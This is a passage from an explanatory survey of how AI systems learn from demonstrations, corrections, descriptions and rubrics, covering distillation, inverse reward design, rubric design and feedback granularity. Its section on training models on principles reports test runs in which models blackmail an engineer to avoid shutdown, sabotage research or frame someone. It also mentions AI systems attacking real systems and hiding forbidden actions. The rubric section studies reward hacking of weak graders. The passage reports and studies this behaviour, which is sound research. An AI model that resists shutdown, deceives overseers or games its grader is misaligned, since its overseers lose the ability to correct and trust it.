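| Training | Contest mathematics (AIME'24) | Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

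AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the lead over reinforcement learning there is about two problems. The tenfold difference in compute is more impressive. Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with a student model that had reached 60% on the contest problems by imitating 400,000 answers. On-policy distillation raised its score to 70% with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimates by extrapolation that plain imitation would have needed about two million prompts to reach the same score.

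These figures don't include training the teacher. In another experiment, the company trained a model with 70 steps of reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model, which matched it in fewer than ten steps. The company's explanation is that reinforcement learning spends most of its effort searching for a good strategy, while distillation only passes on what an earlier search found.

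Fu, Huang and colleagues see signs of a wider shift towards on-policy distillation in public reports on Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5. But like DAgger, the method relies on a teacher that can recover from a student's bad start. Song and Zheng report that in mathematics a teacher's accuracy falls as the student's unfinished answer gets longer. Some developers respond by training the teacher to continue from the student's mistakes, and others check the teacher on each prompt and switch to ordinary rewards where it fails. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that a good teacher needs more than a higher score. Its way of thinking must be compatible with the student's, and it must be able to do something the student's training hasn't already covered.

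### Fine-tuning and forgetting

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a language model's training on examples of good answers, so it is a form of behavioral cloning. It can teach new facts, but it can also damage skills unrelated to the examples.

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small chatbot, on its internal documents. It then tested how well the model knew the company and followed instructions.

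| Model | Company knowledge | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

In the last row, the teacher was the original model, which had no information about the company but still followed instructions well. The student recovered that skill and kept what it had learned from the documents.

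The company also fine-tuned a larger model on its own freshly written answers. This should have changed nothing, but the model got worse at following instructions. The likely reason is that any finite batch of answers differs slightly from the model's average behaviour, so each update changes the model a little. After the first update, the model is training on answers from an earlier version of itself.

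Models trained with reinforcement learning seem to forget less, a finding Thinking Machines Lab cites from *RL's Razor*, a 2025 paper by Shenfeld and colleagues. This fits the argument about compounding error, because a model that trains on its own current answers stays near what it already does. But the company didn't run reinforcement learning on its documents, so the table compares only fine-tuning and distillation. Such a test would also have been odd, because a model that has never seen a company's documents will hardly ever guess what is in them, so there would be almost no correct answers to reward.

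The evidence on generalisation is weaker. In the Qwen results, reinforcement learning improved the science score by 5.7 points and the mathematics score by 12.6, so the gains weren't confined to one test. But the table doesn't include a model that used the same computing time for more fine-tuning, so it can't show that reinforcement learning generalises better than more fine-tuning would.

### What a perfect copy still gets wrong

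All the guarantees above compare the learner with its teacher, and Foster and colleagues state that the teacher may perform poorly. If the owner clips the door frame on one in ten trips to the living room, a policy that always takes the owner's most common action will avoid the frame and drive better than the owner. But if the owner clips the frame every time because they hold the controller at an angle, the robot will clip it every time too.

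Thinking Machines Lab calls its distillation score "unhackable" because a student can only score well by writing what the teacher would probably have written. This is an advantage over a reward model, which may give high scores to answers unlike any in its training data, but the distillation score still rewards the student for copying the teacher's mistakes.

A learner trained only to match its teacher has nothing left to learn once it does. Developers can get past this limit by adding another signal, such as preferences after demonstrations. A stronger teacher raises the limit, but a small student may be unable to reach it. Song and Zheng describe experiments in which improving the teacher helped a student of fixed size up to a point, then made the student worse.

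A weak teacher can still be useful if it has improved. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the teacher before and after reinforcement learning, and passes on only the change. In simplified form, the student's target is

target(token) ∝ π_student(token) · π_after(token) / π_before(token)

where π_student is the student's policy at the start of training. Suppose a student chooses correctly between two tokens half the time. Reinforcement learning has raised the teacher's chance of choosing the right one from 20% to 40%. If the student imitated this teacher, it would drop from 50% to 40%. The teacher's chance of the right token has doubled, though, and its chance of the wrong one has fallen by a quarter. Applying those changes to the student gives weights of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, so its new target for the right token is 1 / 1.375, or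 73%. The method assumes that what helped the teacher will also help the student.

A person's demonstrations, corrections and commands may depend on information the learner doesn't have. For example, an owner might steer a robot past the study because a guest is asleep inside. The robot cannot see through the door, so it may learn never to enter the study, or to enter it on random nights, but it cannot learn to avoid the study only when a guest is asleep there.

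*PAST* (2026) proves with a small example that a perfect teacher can be useless when it knows something the student doesn't. The task is to write T binary digits that are all the same. The student picks each digit by tossing a coin, so with T = 10 it succeeds with probability 1/512. The teacher sees the student's whole attempt and recommends the attempt's last digit at every position. A teacher that followed this advice would succeed every time. But when the student chooses an earlier digit, it doesn't know what the last one will be. Across many attempts the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often, so the student imitates the teacher best by continuing to toss a coin.

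The proof is relevant to a popular shortcut, in which developers who have no stronger model give a copy of the student the worked solution and use that copy as the teacher. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, starting from a small model's failed attempt, the copy with the solution reached the right answer 77% of the time, against 37% for the student. With an unrelated solution the figure was 32%, so the advantage came from the solution's content. The student won't have the solution when people use it, and training it to match a teacher whose advantage depends on the solution can leave it less certain than before.

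As one would expect, *DOPD* (2026) reports that when only the teacher had the extra information, the student improved a little faster at first and then got worse. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), one cause is that a teacher who knows the answer doesn't hesitate or check its work, so the student learns to leave out reasoning that it still needs.

A teacher's extra information is harmless if the learner can infer it from what it observes. *One Symptom, Three Levers* describes a driving program that sees an exact map of its surroundings and teaches another that has only a camera. This works because the camera image shows most of what is on the map. Mario's teacher likewise had full access to the game's internal state, and its student still learned from the screen. Human teachers can unintentionally give language models examples that depend on information the models lack. If people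 write confident answers to questions the model knows nothing about, it can learn to sound confident without learning the facts.

A learner can also attribute a demonstrator's action to the wrong cause, even when it can observe the right one. Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine named this *causal confusion* in 2019. In one of their examples, a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so a learner trained to imitate them may learn to brake when the light is on. It then never starts braking, because the light comes on only after the brakes are applied. Hiding the dashboard would improve this learner's driving, so giving a learner more information can make it perform worse.

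Cloning cannot detect the mistake because both explanations predict the same actions in the recordings. This resembles the ambiguity of a demonstration that fits several reward functions, but here the policy itself is wrong. To reveal the mistake, the teacher would have to act in a situation where the two explanations predict different actions. DAgger provides such an example as soon as the car fails to brake and the teacher says that it should have.

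### Does a correction apply here or everywhere?

A correction takes less effort to give than a demonstration, but it rarely shows how widely it applies. Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of tea over a laptop, and its owner pulls its arm aside. The owner may want it to avoid that laptop, anything electrical, or that end of the table, and may object only when the cup is full. A command such as "not over there" is ambiguous in the same way. If the robot interprets the correction too narrowly, the owner will have to repeat it, but too broad an interpretation may lead the robot to stop using half the table.

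One difficulty in learning from a correction is working out how much of the robot's behaviour the person objected to. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people supervising a pick-and-place robot arm, which they could stop and redirect at any time. Wang and Fitzgerald turned each correction into comparisons and used these to train models of what the person valued. One set of comparisons ranked the corrected motion above what the robot had planned to do next. Another used the moments before the person stepped in, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse.

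The researchers tested how well the models inferred the person's goal and predicted how many seconds remained before a correction. The goal error is a KL divergence, and lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Comparisons used for training | Error in the goal | Error in the timing |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected motion over planned motion, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Corrected motion over planned motion, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
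| Each moment before the correction over the next one | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Every earlier moment over every later one | 0.22 | 1.14 s |

The way people corrected the arm best predicted what they wanted, and the timing of their corrections best predicted when they would correct it again. The last two rows show that comparing neighbouring moments worked better than ranking the entire run before the correction. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the timing of a correction is evidence about a local change, so a robot shouldn't assume that its behaviour was getting steadily worse beforehand.

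The robot also shouldn't treat the corrected motion as ideal. Someone who pulls the arm out of trouble shows an acceptable way to recover from that position, which may not be the route they would have chosen from the start. Wang and Fitzgerald's models worked about as well for people whose corrections weren't in the training data. The models haven't yet been used to control a robot, so we don't know whether they would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

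The robot also has to work out why the person corrected it. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. The paper suggests that the person should sometimes move the objects instead of correcting the motion. The robot replays the same motion in a virtual scene while the person rearranges the objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the robot can infer that the laptop was the problem.

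The researchers tested this in a simulated scene where a cup stood next to the laptop and only the laptop mattered. When trained on corrections to the robot's motion, all four models learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood rather than the laptop itself, another case of causal confusion. When the researchers created training examples by moving the laptop instead, one model learned roughly the right rule. That model represents the scene by the position of the robot's hand relative to each object, so moving an object one way has the same effect as moving the hand the other way. Two models with more flexible inputs avoided too wide an area around the laptop, and the fourth, an older method, couldn't connect the rule with the laptop at all. The researchers made all the examples themselves, so the test doesn't show whether ordinary users would think to move the laptop.

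In the last test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The two flexible models made almost no errors with a closed cup, but they needed as many examples of a closed cup, marked "no preference", as of an open one. An owner who steps in only when something is going wrong would never provide the closed-cup examples.

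## Learning from descriptions of goals and principles

An owner who wants a robot to keep open cups away from the laptop can say, "Don't carry open drinks over the laptop." The robot then doesn't have to work out from corrections which object matters or when. The rule also still applies when the laptop is moved to another table. But the robot has to recognize an open drink, and the owner may have forgotten to mention the phone beside the laptop.

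### When to instruct and when to describe

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked when a helpful person should give an instruction and when a description would do more good. In their example, a guide advises tourists who are picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of a number for its colour and a number for its texture:

| Colour | Value | Texture | Value |
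|---|---|---|---|
| Green | +2 | Spotted | +1 |
| Red | 0 | Solid | 0 |
| Blue | −2 | Striped | −1 |

There are nine kinds of mushroom, worth between +3 and −3. Each patch contains three different kinds, and the tourist picks one. The guide knows all the values but sees only the first patch, and can send only one message.

Sumers and colleagues call an instruction such as "Take the spotted red one" a *partial policy*, because it specifies what to do only in patches that contain a spotted red mushroom. A tourist who takes it literally picks at random in other patches. A description such as "Blue is worth −2" states a fact about the reward function. A tourist who takes it literally rules out every reward function in which blue has a different value and assumes nothing about the other features.

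The better message depends on the *horizon* H, the number of patches the tourist will visit after hearing it. A guide who wants the tourist to do well should choose the message with the highest value of

U = (1/H) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/H) × (average reward in an unknown patch)

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a solid red one (0) and a spotted blue one (−1). To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the tourist always takes the mushroom that looks best and breaks ties at random.

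| Message | This patch | Unknown patch | U at H = 1 | U at H = 2 | U at H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | **1** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth +2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction leads the tourist to the best mushroom in this patch, a spotted red one, but only a third of other patches contain one. A tourist who knows about blue still has to guess between the two red mushrooms here, but the knowledge helps in most other patches. Knowing about green doesn't help here, though it is the most useful fact in all other patches. Even the best possible instruction, "Take the spotted green one", would earn an average of only 0.75 in an unknown patch.

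Instructions have a bigger advantage over descriptions at H = 1 when there are more options. A description is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms but often not the best of nine, whereas an instruction always identifies the best one.

### Inferring what the guide had in mind

A literal tourist misses some of the information in an instruction. If the guide recommends the spotted red mushroom, the guide presumably values it more than the other two, which is evidence about how much the guide values colours and textures in general. The tourist can recover this information with the same exponential choice rule that Jeon and colleagues use, by assuming that the guide picks a message with probability proportional to exp(β · U) and working out which values would make that choice likely.

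This requires a value for H. If the guide was thinking only about the first patch, the instruction is weak evidence about anything else. If the guide had four patches in mind, it is much stronger. The tourist usually doesn't know which, but the type of message is a clue, because guides with a short horizon prefer instructions and guides with a long one prefer descriptions. Sumers and colleagues' listener therefore infers both at once:

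P(values | message) ∝ Σ P(message | values, H) · P(H) · P(values)

where the sum runs over the possible horizons. A robot could use the same reasoning to decide whether "not over there" applies only to this cup of tea.

To test the theory, the researchers recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus. Each tourist was going to visit one, two or four patches. In the resulting 2,772 messages, guides mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to those with more. More than 90 of the guides used both.

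The researchers then gave each message to simulated learners that could also learn from experience. Each learner picked 25 mushrooms and saw a noisy reward after each pick. Its *regret* is the total reward it missed by not always picking the best mushroom available.

| Learner | Reward in an unknown patch, from the message alone | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Receives no message | Not applicable | 12.14 |
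| Takes the message literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |

The literal reading accounts for about 70% of the total reduction in regret, so most of the benefit came from having a message at all. The absolute numbers are less informative because the researchers deliberately chose a task that a learner could manage alone, and a message would help more if the rewards were noisier.

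Inferring the horizon helped only with instructions. Compared with the literal reading, it raised the reward in an unknown patch by 0.42 per instruction and lowered it by 0.07 per description. Descriptions did worse because the listener modeled the guide as caring only about results. Such a guide might exaggerate and say that spotted is worth +2 if that would lead to better picks than the true +1. The participants almost always told the truth, so the listener discounted accurate statements.

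The literal learner had trouble with instructions for a different reason. In 57% of them, the guide named a mushroom other than the best kind overall, usually because the best kind wasn't in the first patch. The literal learner kept picking the named mushroom whenever it appeared, even after discovering that another was better.

The task is much simpler than teaching a robot at home. Each pick has no effect on the next patch, so the learner never has to plan. The learner is also given the exact meaning of "spotted" in advance. A robot may have to learn what "tidy" means before it can use a sentence containing it, and if it ties the word to the wrong feature, it will apply the mistake everywhere. The guides also had only one message each, and the menus gave them exact numbers, which people seldom use when they describe what they like.

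### Treating a stated goal as evidence

A hand-written reward function is also a description of a goal, and it can leave out something its author forgot. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests the robot on dirt and grass but never thinks about lava. Her reward function therefore has no penalty for lava, and the robot drives into it when it lies on the shortest route.

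They propose that the robot should treat the stated reward function as evidence about what its author wanted, and interpret it in light of the situations the author had in mind. Let *w̃* be the stated reward function, *w* the true one, and M the environment the author was thinking of. Then

P(w̃ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M)

This is the choice rule again. The options are all the reward functions the author could have written, and the grounding function maps each one to the behaviour it would produce in M. The formula doesn't include how w̃ would perform outside M, because the author considered only M.

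For example, suppose an owner gives a robot the goal of reaching its dock, with a penalty of one point per step. The direct route takes five steps but has wet paint on it, and a detour takes nine. A robot that knows nothing about paint might consider three values for crossing it, −10, 0 and +10, and start by giving each a probability of one third. The home had no wet paint when the owner wrote the goal, so the owner would have written the same goal whichever value was correct, and reading it leaves the probabilities at one third.

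| Route | Paint is −10 | Paint is 0 | Paint is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the paint | −15 | −5 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that takes the goal literally assumes that paint is worth 0 and drives through it. A robot that considers all three possible values and maximises the average reward also drives through it, because the values average to 0. Uncertainty alone doesn't protect the floor, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot act cautiously by choosing the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

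The method also helps when a robot ties a word to the wrong feature. In one test, the robot had two sensors whose terrain readings always matched in the original environment. In the new environment, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The stated goal relied on one sensor, but a goal that relied on the other would have worked just as well in the original environment. The cautious robot therefore went to a square that registered as the target on both. In the dashboard light example, the same reasoning would at least show that there were two possible explanations for braking.

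The researchers tested inverse reward design in small gridworlds where lava covered 5% of the new maps. When the robot had a separate label for each type of terrain, the method reliably kept it out of the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings per square. The method still worked well if the designer's reward function used those readings directly, but it did worse if a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Such a classifier has no category for lava and may label it a target, which hides the difference between lava and familiar terrain that should have led the robot to avoid it.

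The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything its author didn't foresee, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They expect robots will need to ask the author follow-up questions. The worst case also depends on where the reward function puts zero, which is usually arbitrary, so they had to pick a reference point. Comparing each route with typical behaviour in the original environment worked best.

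The robot must also know which environment the designer had in mind, and the true reward function has to be among those it considers. The 2017 version is limited to weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps that form for the stated reward function but lets the true one take other forms. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) asks designers to write a separate reward function for each of several environments, then treats each as evidence about a single true one. This is easier for designers, who no longer need one reward function that works in every environment, and it led to better performance.

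Someone who thinks of lava when describing a task can mention it before the robot encounters any. Sumers and colleagues count this as one of the two main benefits of applying inverse reward design to language instead of numerical reward functions. For example, a guide can warn a tourist about a poisonous mushroom that isn't in the current patch, so the tourist can learn about it without picking one.

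### Training language models on principles

People who write principles for language models have no short list of features to refer to. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models explains in ordinary prose how Claude should act and why. Claude still has to work out what the document implies for situations it doesn't cover.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied which kinds of training help with that. Their main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did the wrong thing in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained copies of it on different sets of conversations.

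| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with ethical reasoning added | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite | Not reported | 19% |

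Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to the ones in the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Conversations in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data, even though the model did not have to act itself.

The last row shows that advice does not always help much. For the good version, a model compared each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit. Without that step, nearly all the benefit disappeared.

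By the definitions used here, all these conversations are demonstrations, because the model learned to imitate them. So the table compares demonstrations with and without good reasons, and doesn't show that a description can replace a demonstration.

In a second set of experiments, which came closer to pure description, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, written as ordinary text instead of conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The model learned the facts less well when the researchers turned the documents into questions and answers. They suspect this is because models usually learn facts from documents and mostly learn how to behave from conversations.

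The training on advice also improved results on a separate automated audit, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like dilemmas improved only the test score. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Training on the test therefore leaves the problem in place and deprives the developer of a way to detect it.

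### When principles conflict or don't carry over

The blackmail test is partly a test of conflicting principles. In one version, the model has the goal of serving American interests and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often argued that a shutdown would stop them from serving the goal. One acknowledged that blackmail was an "ethical gray area" but did it anyway.

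Whoever wrote "serve American interests" surely assumed that this excluded blackmail. After the advice training, the model reasoned that its goal didn't justify every means of achieving it and that the company was entitled to shut it down. Reasons may have helped so much because a model that has learned why principles matter can better guess which one should give way when two conflict. A list of principles doesn't settle this, and no author can rank every pair for every situation.

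A model can also connect a principle to the wrong subject. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They had apparently learned some of the principles as facts about a character, without fully applying them to themselves. Kutasov and colleagues found this gap even in Claude Opus 4.5.

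In December 2026, seven months after that study, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful summary of the field in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the work of Anthropic's team studying what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

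Both accounts can be right. Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over and several didn't, and they tested them mostly on fictional dilemmas with older models. They say they don't fully understand why the documents work, and that their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar approach. Training a model on documents about misaligned AI made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained in reasoning. Whether the documents showed aligned or misaligned AI made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

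OpenAI describes these results as early and says that other versions of the method may work better. Differences in the later stage of training may explain part of the disagreement. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents survived reinforcement learning, but their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which should help to preserve the benefit. Training on mathematics or code does not reward that behaviour. The documents and tests also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

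### How models game rubrics

A developer who wants to reward a model for following a description usually turns the description into a rubric. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score because anyone can read the criteria. But the model will learn whatever earns marks, which can differ from what the developer wanted if the grader awards a mark the answer doesn't deserve or the rubric leaves out something that matters.

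In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical and scientific questions, and another language model graded its answers. Three much stronger models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The weaker of two graders agreed with this panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the stronger grader agreed on 92% of both.

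To see what training was teaching the model, they looked only at criteria for which it had just begun to get credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of new credits that all three judges reject) / (weight of all new credits)

| Grader | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

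By the end of training, most of the model's gain in score from the weaker grader was undeserved. The grader's score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, this model's score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement.

The researchers sorted 53,447 undeserved credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, the grader accepted a related but different idea, or an answer that was only on the right topic. In these cases the grader, too, tied words to the wrong features. The weaker grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the stronger one, but the three causes occurred in almost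 the same proportions.

A better grader doesn't help with what the rubric leaves out. After training with the stronger grader on medical questions, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics. When the same three judges compared answers without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers had changed as follows:

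| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria, nine that each require a fact and one that requires the answer to contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer with five of the facts scores 6 out of 10, while a long answer with eight of the facts and three false claims scores 8.

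Rubrics probably focus on what to include because it is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead. The doctors who wrote HealthBench's rubrics put more weight on mistakes and omissions, but 76% of the total weight was still on including things. Mahmoud and colleagues call their evidence correlational. They trained each model once and didn't test whether changing a rubric's balance improved the answers. Their judges are language models, though these agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

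They did find a way to tell when training has stopped helping, which developers can't learn from the grader's score. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write answers, and checked how likely the model would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric:

gap = average of [log π(answer | prompt) − log π(answer | prompt and rubric)]

with both logarithms averaged over the tokens in the answer. The gap is normally negative and approaches zero as the model learns to write, unprompted, what it would write with the rubric in view. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's score, and it needs no outside judge. It tracks how well the model follows the rubric, however, so it probably can't warn a developer that the rubric itself is incomplete.

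Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. It measures success by the gap between the scores of the training grader and those of a stronger one. This gap should reveal undeserved credit, but removing criteria at random cannot add a criterion the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) raises a similar objection to all methods that act during training, because they leave the rubric's defects in place, and instead repairs the rubric before training begins.

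An author who fixes a rubric before training still has to guess what the model will do. Inverse reward design suggests this is hard because the author wrote the criteria with ordinary answers in mind, and had no reason to penalise twenty consecutive doubtful claims when no model was writing that way. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding criteria for specific errors and updating rubrics during training, when the author can see what the model has started to do. They haven't yet tested this approach, which would take more of the author's time.

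## How granularity changes the number of trials an agent needs

An owner watches a robot tidy the kitchen for ten minutes and sees it put a wet mug on a book. The owner can give the same thumbs-down immediately or at the end, but waiting makes it much harder for the robot to work out which action was bad.

### Place, content and scale

In their 2024 taxonomy, Metz and colleagues treat the three parts of granularity (place in time, content and scale) as dimensions separate from each other and from whether the person is evaluating, instructing or describing.

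| What the owner does | Place in time | Content | Levels on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presses thumbs-down as the robot puts down the mug | One step | This run | 2 |
| Gives the whole evening 73 on a scale from 1 to 100 | Whole run | This run | 100 |
| Says "Put that mug on the rack" | One step | This run | No scale |
| Scores "wet things on books" from 1 to 10 | No particular time | A general feature | 10 |

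A thumbs-down at exactly the right moment is still only a judgement. The robot can't learn from it where the mug should go, unless there were only two options and rejecting one leaves the other. Instructions can also be coarse in time, as when the owner demonstrates the whole evening's tidying without pointing out which parts matter.

### Credit assignment

When a robot gets a thumbs-down after a run of 40 decisions, it has to work out which of them to blame, a problem called *credit assignment*. If the only mistake was putting a wet mug on a book, a simple learner still makes all 40 decisions less likely. It recovers with enough runs, because the other 39 decisions also turn up in runs that earn praise and the mistake doesn't. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that when runs are long, a single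 signal may reveal little about which parts helped and which did harm.

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much difference the feedback can make in a simple case. An agent has to find a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps that solves a mathematics problem. Each step has S options, and only one is right. The agent proposes a whole sequence, receives feedback and tries again.

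With ten options and six steps, this is like finding a six-digit code. Suppose the code is 471903 and the agent tries 475922.

| What the agent finds out | Message | Order of complexity | With S = 10, L = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | "Wrong" | S^L | 1,000,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | "The third digit is wrong" | S × L | 60 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | "The third digit should be 1" | L | 6 |
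| The answer | "The code is 471903" | Constant | 1 |

With all-or-nothing feedback, "wrong" rules out only the code the agent just tried. The agent can do no better than work through the list, which takes up to a million attempts and about half a million on average.

If the message identifies the first wrong digit, the agent can solve the six-digit code one digit at a time. It changes the first digit until the message points to a later one, which takes at most nine wrong attempts, then keeps the first digit and moves to the next. It finds the whole code after at most 54 wrong attempts.

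**A correction.** Each message supplies a digit, so the agent needs at most six.

**The answer.** One message is enough, whatever the length of the code.

A seventh digit would multiply the number of trials by ten with all-or-nothing feedback, but add only ten trials with feedback on the first wrong step and one with corrections.

Most of the saving in this example comes from identifying which step is wrong, and feedback that does this, such as "the third digit is wrong", is still evaluative. Identifying the step helps most when a task is long. When each step has many options, more of the saving comes from correcting the mistake. If each step could be any of a million sentences, an agent told only which step went wrong first would still need on the order of six million trials, while corrections would take six messages.

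Feedback on every digit, rather than only on the first wrong one, reduces the number of attempts further. The agent can try 000000, then 111111 and so on, and know the code by its tenth attempt. In another of Xu and colleagues' examples, each digit is either 0 or 1. A single attempt then reveals the whole string, because a digit that isn't 0 must be 1.

### The transfer eluder dimension

The orders of complexity in the table are upper bounds on what Xu and colleagues call the *transfer eluder dimension*. It adapts the *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for agents that learn from rewards.

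An agent that tries actions one at a time is still uncertain about the next action's reward if two hypotheses fit all the feedback so far but predict clearly different rewards for that action. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the agent is uncertain about each action's reward before trying it. It is a "transfer" dimension because the agent learns from feedback but has to predict rewards.

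If the agent is told only that a code is wrong, almost any untried code could still be right, so the agent may have to try nearly every code. Once the agent has seen the correct code, it knows the reward for all of them.

The dimension also limits the agent's regret, here again the total reward it misses. Xu and colleagues prove that for an agent using their algorithm, regret after T attempts grows no faster than roughly

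T^(3/4) · √d

where d is the transfer eluder dimension. (This leaves out a factor that grows slowly with the number of hypotheses.) Because T^(3/4) grows more slowly than T, the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero. With stronger assumptions about how the agent checks hypotheses against feedback, T^(3/4) improves to √T.

### What the agent has to be able to trust

The proof rests on three premises:

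- The agent can interpret the feedback. Given a hypothesis and a message, it can check whether the message contradicts the hypothesis.
- The feedback is unbiased. Individual messages may be wrong, but on average no other hypothesis fits them better than the true one.
- The truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers, and the agent can tell how much reward each hypothesis implies for each action.

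The check in the first premise can only rule out hypotheses. Xu and colleagues compare it to a unit test, which can expose a faulty program but cannot prove a program correct. Even this limited check requires the agent and the teacher to divide the solution into the same steps. Otherwise, "the third step" will refer to different things.

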